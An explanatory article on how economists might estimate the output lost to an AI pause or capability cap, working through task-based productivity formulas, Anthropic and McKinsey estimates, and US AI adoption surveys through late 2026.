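# Estimates of the economic cost of pausing AI or capping its capabilities

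## What a pause or a cap is, and what counts as its cost

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) is a temporary halt or sharp slowdown in the development of more capable frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. A capability cap is a lasting limit on what AI systems can do or are allowed to do. Supporters of both mainly cite safety. They want time to learn how to control very capable systems, or want nobody to build some of them at all. Either policy would also give up some output, meaning goods and services that further AI progress would have helped the economy produce. Few people have tried to estimate that loss directly.

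The proposals became concrete in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

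Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a looser approach, slowing the rate of improvement without halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable but still asked for a slowdown. Eli Lifland (2026) replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argued that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. The proposals thus include a permanent cap, a temporary pause and slower progress, and you can infer little about the others from an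 estimate made for one of them.

### The loss as a gap between two paths

The counterfactual is the path the economy would have taken without the pause or cap. In any given year, the cost of the policy is the difference:

loss = output on the counterfactual path − output under the policy

Nobody can observe the economy both with and without a pause or cap, so at least one of the two paths always comes from a model. Economists combine the yearly losses into one figure by taking their present value, which is what a stream of future gains or losses is worth today after discounting.

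The formula does not include today's output, so a pause could be costly even if the economy grew faster during it than it does now, as long as growth would have been faster still without the pause. Counting everything AI would ever have added as a cost of the pause overstates the cost. Models that exist when a pause begins can stay in use, and their economic effect grows through diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms, households and work processes.

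So the counterfactual gain from AI has two parts. Call D the part that existing capabilities would yield as they diffuse, and N the part that needs new capabilities. With D′ and N′ for the same quantities under the policy,

loss = (D − D′) + (N − N′)

If a policy stops every new capability and leaves existing systems alone, then D′ equals D, N′ is zero, and the loss is N. A real policy would probably let some new capability through, which makes N′ positive. It would also change D′, which could rise above D because chips that would have trained new models can serve customers instead, or fall below D if investors stop paying for data centres. The line between D and N is also partly a convention. When a new model takes over a job that an older one already did, only the improvement belongs in N, and a forecaster who credits the new model with the whole job will overstate the cost of a pause.

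People disagree widely about the relative size of the two parts. The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that stopping AI would shut off the source of nearly all growth. A commenter replied that growth would still climb comfortably above 5 percent a year if basic AI intelligence were frozen at 2027 levels, because people would keep adapting it to uses like robotics. The first view puts almost all of the gain in N, while the second implies that D alone would bring faster growth than the United States has sustained in recent decades. The pause model in Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) makes the split an explicit input called "training dependence".

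How fast AI would progress without a pause or cap is uncertain. By early 2026, computing costs alone had reached about $500 million for a frontier training run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If spending on that scale fails to earn revenue, companies may cut it sharply, and progress would slow without any policy. A pause that began during such a slowdown would cost much less than one that interrupted a boom.

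### A permanent cap, a temporary pause and slower progress

Suppose output starts at 100 and, without any policy, grows by 4 percent a year. Of that growth, 2 points come from everything other than AI, 1 point from the diffusion of existing systems and 1 point from new capabilities. These rates are invented, and real diffusion would tail off instead of adding a steady point for 20 years, but they are enough to show how the policies differ. A permanent cap removes the point from new capabilities, so growth runs at 3 percent. A two-year pause removes that point for two years. Slower progress halves it throughout, so growth runs at 3.5 percent. The last column adds up each policy's yearly losses over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year.

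| Path | Output in year 2 | Output in year 10 | Output in year 20 | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 108.2 | 148.0 | 219.1 | – |
| Permanent cap | 106.1 | 134.4 | 180.6 | 167 |
| Two-year pause | 106.1 | 145.2 | 214.9 | 34 |
| Slower progress | 107.1 | 141.1 | 199.0 | 86 |

The cap and the pause reduce output by the same amount over the first two years. After the pause, growth returns to 4 percent and output stays about 1.9 percent below the counterfactual. This one-time change in the size of output is called a level effect. The cap has a growth effect, meaning it changes the yearly growth rate, so output falls further below the counterfactual each year, and the gap reaches almost 18 percent by year 20.

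Slower progress also has a growth effect, which is easy to underrate. It costs half as much as the pause in year 2 but about two and a half times as much over the whole period. These figures hold only if the slowdown never ends. A slowdown that delays new models by a year or two in total, which is closer to what Amodei hopes for, would have costs much more like those of the pause.

The pause row also leaves out catch-up, meaning faster progress after a pause that makes up for some or all of the delay. If growth ran at 5 percent in years 3 and 4, output would be back on the no-policy path by the end of year 4. The economy would have lost about 4 units of output by then, roughly two weeks' worth at the starting rate, and would lose no more after that.

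### What a policy has to specify

The clearest statement of the question is an online forum post from 1 September 2026, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, in which Charlie Guthmann (2026) asked how much of AI's benefit the world would lose per unit of time if frontier training runs stopped or slowed heavily. Guthmann remarked that great analysis of the question seemed to be missing, then sketched a policy precise enough to estimate. Under this policy, the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a system at the level of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra become public. Teams may still fine-tune the model (train it a little further), with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year. They may also improve harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through long tasks) and the interfaces through which other programs call it.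 Firms may reorganise their work around the model, and engineers may run it more efficiently. Guthmann asked how this policy would affect GDP growth and capability growth over one year, five years and *n* years.

Publishing the weights matters more than it may seem to. Outside a pause, companies charge for access to their best models, so a pause that gave one away could push D′ above D. Guthmann's list leaves other things open, and an estimator has to settle them all:

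- Which training stops. Proposals often measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under approval and monitoring. The limit lies below some models already released: they put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Existing AI would stay in use. There is also disagreement, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records, over whether a threshold should count only the first large training run or also the later training that refines a model and the compute that runs it.

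- Whether models may improve by other means. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) takes a catalogue of past innovations, works out how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute limits, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. Anyone who prices a limit on compute as though capability stood still will overstate the loss.

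- Whether inference may get cheaper. Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, and the group expects human engineers to go on making it more efficient. The cost of a fixed level of capability has been falling fast in any case. By 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), less than $10 million was enough to reproduce a model whose training had cost tens of millions three years earlier.

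- Whether robotics and other specialised work may continue. The commenter who expected growth above 5 percent was counting on it. Rules aimed at frontier models can catch other users: Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

- When the policy starts and how long it lasts. The writer Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, described a "surgical pause" timed for just before dangerous AI arrives. A later start freezes a higher level of capability, so more of the gain has already moved from N into D. Sanders and Casar give their pause no end date, only a condition. Scher and colleagues think theirs could last decades, and over most forecasting horizons that amounts to a cap.

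- Where it applies. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues reckon, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. American firms might then buy from abroad what they could no longer buy at home, if the law let them. World output would lose less than under a global halt, and American developers would still lose the sales.

- What happens afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, worried about "partial pauses" that stop large training runs but not algorithms, post-training improvements or the expansion of hardware. When such a pause ends, progress could be much faster than it would have been by default. For Karnofsky that was a danger. In an account of lost output it counts as catch-up, and lowers the bill.

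### Withdrawing systems already in use

A policy can stop new capabilities or remove ones that people already rely on. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available.

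The cost of such an order falls on D and begins the same day. It equals the value customers were getting from the withdrawn models, minus the value they can get from the next best, plus the cost of switching. Stopping new capability costs nothing on the first day, but the cost grows as the gap widens between what people have and what they would have had otherwise. Anthropic also warned that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, would essentially halt all new model deployments. Such a freeze would fall between the two cases, because companies could keep training new models but nobody outside could use them.

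Some pauses would withdraw service as a side effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. If a pause sends all the compute to customers, they get more computing but no better models. In another plan, the company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, with all spare compute still going to safety. Under this plan, customers lose the entire value of the service over the first two years, but 13 percent of its total value over five years. The percentage lost depends heavily on the horizon because compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so most of the five-year value comes late.

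### What most published figures measure

Most published figures on AI and growth are forecasts of AI's gains and were not designed to estimate the cost of a restriction. They usually compare an economy with AI to one without it. If the forecaster held capability at the level of current models, the figure estimates D, most of which would remain under a pause. If the forecaster assumed steady improvement, the figure combines D and N, and the two have to be separated.

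Forecasts also differ in whether they estimate labour productivity (output per hour worked), total factor productivity (TFP, or output per unit of labour and capital combined) or GDP. A one percent rise in TFP usually raises GDP by more than one percent in the long run, because higher productivity also attracts investment.

Forecasts that look beyond today's models depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. When it is low, the scarcest task or input limits output. Very cheap software, for example, does little for a construction firm that is short of electricians, and new AI capabilities are worth little until they extend to the task that is limiting output. When it is high, AI can keep adding output by doing more of what it already does well, and the forgone N can become very large.

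The few direct estimates also use different units. Gan's percentages refer to the services that one company sells, and the headline results in Bayesian Investor are falls in share prices. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, measures the cost of a cap as the difference in GDP between a model economy where AI remains an assistive tool and one where it can replace human workers.

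## Estimating what current AI systems could add to output

To estimate the cost of a ban on new frontier models, you need D, the gain that existing capabilities would yield as they spread. Economists usually estimate D from the bottom up. They identify which work tasks AI can speed up, estimate how much money that saves, and add up the savings across the economy. The best-known estimates of the TFP gain over ten years range from under 1 percent to about 11 percent. Most of that variation comes from a few inputs that you can check one by one.

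### From single tasks to the whole economy

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the tasks. American studies mostly use O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into the things its workers do.
2. Estimate what share of those tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. Economists call these the exposed tasks and weight them by value, so an hour of legal drafting counts for more than an hour of filing.
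3. Estimate the share of exposed tasks on which AI is worth using. A model may be capable of a task and still cost more than the person who does it now.
4. Estimate the average saving on the tasks that remain.

Under Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain for the whole economy from these savings is roughly the affected share of the economy times the average cost saving. If bookkeeping accounts for $3 of every $100 of output and new software cuts its cost by a third, the economy can produce the same $100 of output with $99 of resources, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, note that the theorem assumes competitive markets without distortions and is a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes but less so for larger ones.

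Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share worth automating × average labour cost saving × labour share

The formula includes the labour share because the experiments behind the third number measure workers' time. Wages are only part of the cost of a task. The rest goes on buildings, equipment and other capital, and the formula includes no savings on those.

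The result is a level effect. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he applied Hulten's theorem to the evidence available when he first circulated the paper in 2024. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs as 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent.

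Take $100 of GDP. Exposed tasks produce $20 of it. AI is worth using on 23 percent of those, which leaves $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost, or about 66 cents. TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (Aghion and Bunel attribute a labour share of 57 percent to him, and with that the result is 0.7 percent.)

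Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and got 6.8 percent. The table replaces his inputs with theirs one at a time, from top to bottom.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
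| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

None of the changes is larger than a factor of three, but the formula multiplies them. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and highest values they found in the literature for each input.

Exposure makes the largest difference. The 20 percent figure comes from a 2023 study of whether a language model could significantly cut the time a task takes. The 60 percent figure comes from research on the abilities that jobs require, and it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. The experiments behind the cost saving tested people on work that suited the models, such as drafting and programming. Extending their results to three fifths of the economy was somewhat optimistic for the models of 2023, but it is less so now.

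Acemoglu's figure for the share of tasks worth automating, 23 percent, was weak. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would profit from using AI on only that share of vision tasks at the costs of the time. Keeping the figure for ten years assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper in that time. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend estimated by Besiroglu and Hobbhahn in 2022, which raises the profitable share to about 50 percent within a decade. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80 percent.

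To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the productivity gains from two experiments, one on customer service agents (14 percent) and one on professional writing (40 percent). He left out a third, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included it and used a later figure for the customer service agents, whose gain had grown to about 25 percent after a few months with the tool. Both papers also treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in cost, which slightly overstates the saving, because someone who gets 25 percent more done in an hour costs only 20 percent less per unit of work.

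The share worth automating deserves the closest attention when estimating the cost of a pause, because a pause can change it. The 50 percent figure depends on computing getting steadily cheaper. If a policy stopped that decline altogether, for instance by halting chip development, the share would stay near 23 percent and Aghion and Bunel's estimated gain would drop from 6.8 to about 3.1 percent. If the policy let engineers keep making existing models cheaper to run, most of the 6.8 percent gain would remain.

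Aghion and Bunel also made a rougher estimate from history. If AI matches the digital boom of the late 1990s, it would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in the 1920s, it would add 1.3. These figures are hard to use for D because the older technologies kept improving while they spread. Factories got little out of electricity until engineers had made motors small enough to give each machine its own. A freeze on motor design in 1900 would have prevented large gains, which a forecast based on the whole electricity wave includes.

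The formula also covers few of the ways AI might raise output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, objects that Acemoglu excludes the most important ones from the start, above all AI's effect on research and development. This is a fair objection to using 0.66 percent as the total effect of AI. It also applies to using that figure for D, since scientists can keep using existing models during a pause, and D should include whatever they discover with them.

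### Time saved in real conversations

Acemoglu relied on a few experiments in narrow jobs, as did Aghion and Bunel. To cover a wider range of work, Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. They had Anthropic's model, Claude, read each transcript and estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude.

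By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and Claude cut the time by about 80 percent. It saved only 20 percent of the time on checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do it quickly, but about 95 percent on compiling information from reports. Claude estimated that curriculum planning would have taken a teacher four and a half hours, and users finished it in 11 minutes.

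Tamkin and McCrory tested the estimates of how long tasks take without AI. Rewording the question made little difference, with the answers correlating at 0.89 or better. They also tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with logged working times. Given only a title and a description of each task, Claude produced estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. This was not far below the 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. But Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, and they were too high more often than too low, which would exaggerate the savings. The test also did not cover estimates of the time people spend when they have AI, which are needed to calculate the savings.

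To estimate the effect on the whole economy, the two authors matched each conversation to an O*NET task. They used Claude to estimate how much of each occupation's working time goes on each task, and weighted occupations by their share of all US wages. They assigned a gain of zero to any task that did not appear in the sample. They then assumed that the US economy would take ten years to adopt AI for every task they observed, and that the models would not change. On those assumptions, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, which would double its pace since 2019 and leave output per hour almost 20 percent higher after a decade. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute very little.

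Tamkin and McCrory did not offer this figure as a forecast. They expected models to improve and left the actual pace of adoption out of the calculation. But because they held the models fixed, their figure is one of the few published estimates of D that needs no adjustment for later models.

One step in Tamkin and McCrory's arithmetic roughly doubles their result. Acemoglu enters a 27 percent saving as 0.27, but Tamkin and McCrory take the natural logarithm of the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. An 80 percent time saving makes a task five times as fast, so they enter it as ln 5, or 1.61. Acemoglu's method would enter it as 0.80.

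If a task fills a tenth of the working day, cutting its time by 80 percent frees 8 percent of the day. If the worker spreads that time evenly over the whole job, output rises by just under 9 percent. The logarithm gives about 17 percent, which requires the worker to keep spending a tenth of the day on the task and produce five times as much of it, and the extra output has to be worth having. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which is too optimistic wherever other tasks are the bottleneck. For example, a developer who writes code five times as fast may still wait just as long for someone to approve it.

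Converted to TFP, the 1.8 points become about 1.1 points a year, or 11 percent over the decade, some 16 times Acemoglu's result. The larger saving, 1.61 against 0.27, accounts for a factor of six. The amount of work affected accounts for another factor of about two and a half. If the 80 percent applied evenly, the total would imply that AI speeds up about 11 percent of American labour, weighted by wages, where Acemoglu counts 4.6 percent of tasks. The result therefore depends most on the saving per task, and the evidence for that is thin. It consists of a model's guesses about its own usefulness, published by Anthropic, which sells the model and has an obvious interest in a large number. The paper lists most of these weaknesses and places its result towards the upper end of recent estimates.

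### Failed tasks and checking time

The November calculation counted every task that people brought to Claude, whether or not Claude did it well. Anthropic (2026) revisited the question in its next Economic Index report, published in January and based on data from November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the researchers looked at a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. They found that the success rate fell as tasks became more complex.

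Allowing for failures reduced the 1.8 points to 1.2 for tasks on Claude.ai and 1.0 for the harder tasks sent through the API, according to SaaStr's *5 key takeaways from Anthropic's latest Economic Index*. These are cuts of 33 and 44 percent, so saying the estimate fell "in half" slightly overstates the change. In TFP terms, the revised figures are 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel estimated. The match is partly luck, because Aghion and Bunel assumed a much smaller saving on a much larger share of work.

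Tamkin and McCrory asked Claude to allow for the time users spent reading and reviewing its answers, but transcripts do not record any checking done after the chat ends, so the estimate leaves that time out. A lawyer may spend an hour verifying the citations in a brief that took five minutes to generate. Randomised trials, which time people on the whole job, have usually found savings smaller than 80 percent. The trials that Tamkin and McCrory cite found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases AI made people slower. Some of the gap may be because those trials used older models.

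Workday, a software company with its own products to sell, found in 2026 that reviewing and correcting AI output uses up 37 to 40 percent of the time saved, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*. If that figure holds for Claude, an 80 percent time saving shrinks to about 50 percent. Because the estimate uses a logarithm, the economy-wide gain falls by more than half, from 1.8 points a year to 0.7 or 0.8. Applying this reduction in full on top of the January revision would count some failures twice, because the revision already deducts for failures and Workday's figure includes time spent repairing failed work.

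*AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (ZDNet Korea, 2026) gives a rule of thumb from David Tepper, head of the company Ascerta. Handing a task to an AI agent saves time if its chance of success is greater than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. If a job takes an hour and the result takes ten minutes to check, a success rate of 17 percent is enough. With a success rate of two thirds, the agent saves 30 minutes on average, compared with 50 if it never failed. People may therefore find an unreliable model worth using, but the gain is much smaller than the time saved when everything goes well. The rule leaves out the agent's running costs and the errors that a ten-minute check misses.

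Users also get better with practice. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and more often get a successful answer. Success rates could therefore keep rising during a pause, even if the model didn't change.

### A dollar estimate that depends on the price of AI

In October 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey published *The AI value curve*, a monetary estimate that does include the cost of checking AI's work. For each task, its analysts took the worker's hourly cost, including benefits and overheads, and subtracted the hourly cost of using AI, which covers the model and the human time spent on review and rework. They multiplied the difference by the number of hours AI could take over and kept only the tasks where AI was cheaper. The analysis covered 831 occupations across industries and regions, and EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut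 to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports a total of $2.52 trillion a year worldwide.

AI costs about the same everywhere but wages vary, so the gain from an hour of AI work depends mostly on the wage of the worker it replaces. ZDNet Korea read the following approximate values off the charts. Using AI for an hour of a chief executive's work that it can handle, such as summarising briefing papers, gains about $20 on average worldwide and about $90 in the United States. For software developers, the gains are about $6 and a little over $30. Using AI for an hour of a waiter's work loses about $2.

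The total is very sensitive to price. IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) estimates that if AI cost 30 percent more, the total would fall by 34 percent to $1.67 trillion, and the American part would fall from $960 billion to $640 billion. These figures imply that the AI costs come to at least $2.8 trillion, since a 30 percent increase in them removes $850 billion. People would then cost at least $5.3 trillion to do the same work. The global and American figures both imply that AI saves at most about 47 percent of the labour cost on tasks where it is cheaper than people. That is well below the 80 percent in Anthropic's study and close to what would remain of that 80 percent after Workday's deduction.

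If AI instead became 30 percent cheaper, every task in the total would save more, and tasks that lose money today would become profitable. This would add at least another $850 billion a year without any new capability. A pause could therefore raise D substantially if companies remained free to cut their running costs, or lower it by as much if the pause made chips scarce.

The $960 billion is about 3 percent of US GDP, which by Hulten's theorem would mean a TFP gain of about 3 percent, provided that people put the time they save to equally good use. ZDNet Korea warns that if a company has no plan for the hours AI frees, the gain may be lost to unmeasured slack. The total also leaves out one-off spending on computing, training and reorganisation, and any limits set by employment law. EconoTimes notes that it is not a forecast of GDP growth. McKinsey also has a commercial interest, since it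 advises companies on adopting AI, though its model shows AI losing money on a good deal of work, which would not obviously help it sell that advice.

A year earlier the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, had published a much larger estimate of $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 for the United States alone. That was the midpoint of its scenarios for how widely AI agents and robots would be adopted. The institute thought that capturing this value might depend less on technical breakthroughs than on how companies redesign their work. If so, most of the $2.9 trillion would belong in D, but some of the robots would probably need capabilities that a strict cap would rule out.

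### How quickly the figures go out of date

Each estimate measures AI at a particular date. The table puts them on one scale, using a labour share of 0.6 to convert Anthropic's labour productivity figures to TFP.

| Estimate | What it measures | TFP gain once adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tools available by early 2023, at constant cost | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Much the same tools, with computing 22% cheaper each year | 6.8% |
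| Tamkin and McCrory | Claude in 2025, no allowance for failures | about 11% |
| Anthropic's January revision | Claude in November 2025, failures deducted | 6–7% |
| McKinsey, United States only | AI costs and wages in 2026, review and rework deducted | about 3% |

A cap taking effect in December 2026 would hold AI at about the level of Fable or Astra, the systems in Guthmann's sketch of a pause. The experiments behind the first two rows tested tools from 2022 or earlier, and even the January revision used data from before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models can do more tasks and fail less often at the old ones, so the exposed share, the saving and the success rate have all changed since. In an analysis published by the World Economic Forum (2026) in January, exposure scores for occupations were rising by 9 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent the researchers had expected.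 After about three years, the average score was already 30 percent above the level they had projected for a decade ahead.

An out-of-date estimate of D makes a pause look more expensive than it is. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to raise TFP by 12 percent over ten years if progress continues. With Acemoglu's figure for D, new capabilities account for more than 11 points of that, and a permanent cap would forfeit nearly the whole gain. With Aghion and Bunel's figure they account for about 5 points, and with the November 2025 figure for about 1. The cost of the cap therefore varies by a factor of ten depending on the estimate of D. Subtracting D from the total effect is valid only if both assume the same speed of adoption, and ten years would be fast for AI to reach every firm in the country.

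Raising exposure alone would be the wrong correction, because more capable models can need more computing for each task, and companies tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper. ZDNet Korea cites an estimate that corporate spending on language models tripled in the twelve months to the end of 2025, even as the price per token (the small unit of text companies pay for) dropped. A frontier model might handle twice as many tasks as its predecessor but be worth using on only some of the new ones. The MIT Stone Center has put the formula online as a calculator, so anyone can rerun it with newer inputs. An estimate of a cap's cost should use inputs that describe the best models the policy would leave in use and what they would cost to run under it.

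## Estimating how fast that value arrives without new frontier models

An estimate of D gives the gain after firms have adopted AI, but a two-year pause would end long before most of them have. Estimating the cost of the pause therefore requires knowing how much of D arrives each year and how much of the forgone N would have arrived by the same date.

### From a total gain to a yearly path

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

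share using it in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. If the gain is proportional to use, its yearly contribution to growth peaks at date m, at r/4 times the full gain. With r at 0.5, a technology that eventually adds 7 percent to output adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth in its peak year and much less early and late in its adoption. The same 7 percent spread evenly over ten years would add 0.7 points each year.

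The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. A logistic curve with any ceiling above 24.6 percent can pass through both points. In the table, a ceiling of 100 percent gives an annual growth rate (r) of about 0.50, and a ceiling of 50 percent gives about 0.69.

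| Ceiling on the share of firms | October 2027 | October 2030 | 90% of the way to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 71% | 2033 |
| 50% | 33% | 47% | 2030 |

A year from now the two curves will still be only two points apart, and the survey sometimes moves almost that much in two weeks. Early adoption data therefore give a rough estimate of the speed but very little information about the ceiling, which has to come from a task-based estimate like the one that produces D.

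Productivity gains also lag behind adoption. Verschuere and Cameron point out in the online publication ProMarket that electricity could power factories in 1882 and computers could simplify office tasks in the 1950s, yet neither showed up in productivity statistics for decades. Firms first had to rebuild factories around electric motors or redesign their work around computers. While a firm does this, it pays for staff time, training and software without producing more to sell, so its measured productivity can fall before it rises. Generative AI has spread faster than those technologies. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, it reached about 44 percent of American workers in a third of the time personal computers took. But people used personal computers well before productivity rose, so fast adoption alone doesn't guarantee fast growth.

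The models that a pause prevents would also have taken time to spread. Suppose one of them would add 7 percent to output once every firm used it, starts with 5 percent of firms and spreads at r = 0.5. It would add 0.9 percent after two years, 2.7 percent after five and 6.2 percent after ten. Counting the full 7 percent in the year of release would therefore greatly overstate the cost of the pause in its early years. The spread assumed here may be too slow, though, because a company that has already rebuilt its work around one model can often switch to a better one by changing a setting. N could therefore arrive considerably faster than D did.

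### How many firms and workers use AI

Adoption figures for the same month can differ by a factor of four. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economist Jeffrey Allen compares three surveys from late 2025, which put adoption at about 18 percent of firms in the Census survey, 41 percent of workers in a survey of individuals and 78 percent in a survey of senior business leaders. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) attributes most of the gap to how the surveys weight firms. The Census Bureau gives a ten-person landscaping company the same weight as a bank with 40,000 staff. The leaders' survey weights firms by headcount, so if an executive reports any AI use, all of the firm's employees count towards the adoption figure.

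Payments are another measure of AI adoption. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks the share of its customers that paid for an AI product during the month. That share was 55.9 percent in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that this measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and doesn't measure how heavily staff use the AI products their employer buys.

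| Measure, United States | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, Census data (Kent Applied) | 25.0%, November 2026 | 17.3%, November 2025 |
| Firms paying for AI, Ramp customers (Benaich) | 55.9%, September 2026 | – |
| Workers using generative AI for their job (Harvard University) | 40.5%, August 2026 | 45.2%, May 2026 |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 5.3%, August 2026 | 6.3%, May 2026 |
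| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 2.1%, August 2026 | 2.2%, May 2026 |

The May figures come from *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), which also reports 40.7 percent for November 2025. The share of workers using AI therefore rose in spring and was back where it started by August, while the share of firms kept rising. The one lower reading may be noise or a seasonal dip, but the Census series alone isn't enough to conclude that use is deepening. Walmart paid for part of the worker survey, though the survey's researchers state that the findings are their own.

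The Census series has two breaks that can mislead anyone fitting a curve. Until late 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. So far it seems to have made little difference, with 24.2 percent in the first survey and 25.0 percent in the next.

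Firms' plans have been a decent guide to AI adoption over short periods. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and by late July it stood at 21.8 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share passed 23 percent in late August.

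Most of this use is light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for and called adoption "widespread but shallow". People in most occupations use AI for some tasks, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use it.

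### Unused potential, or overestimated potential

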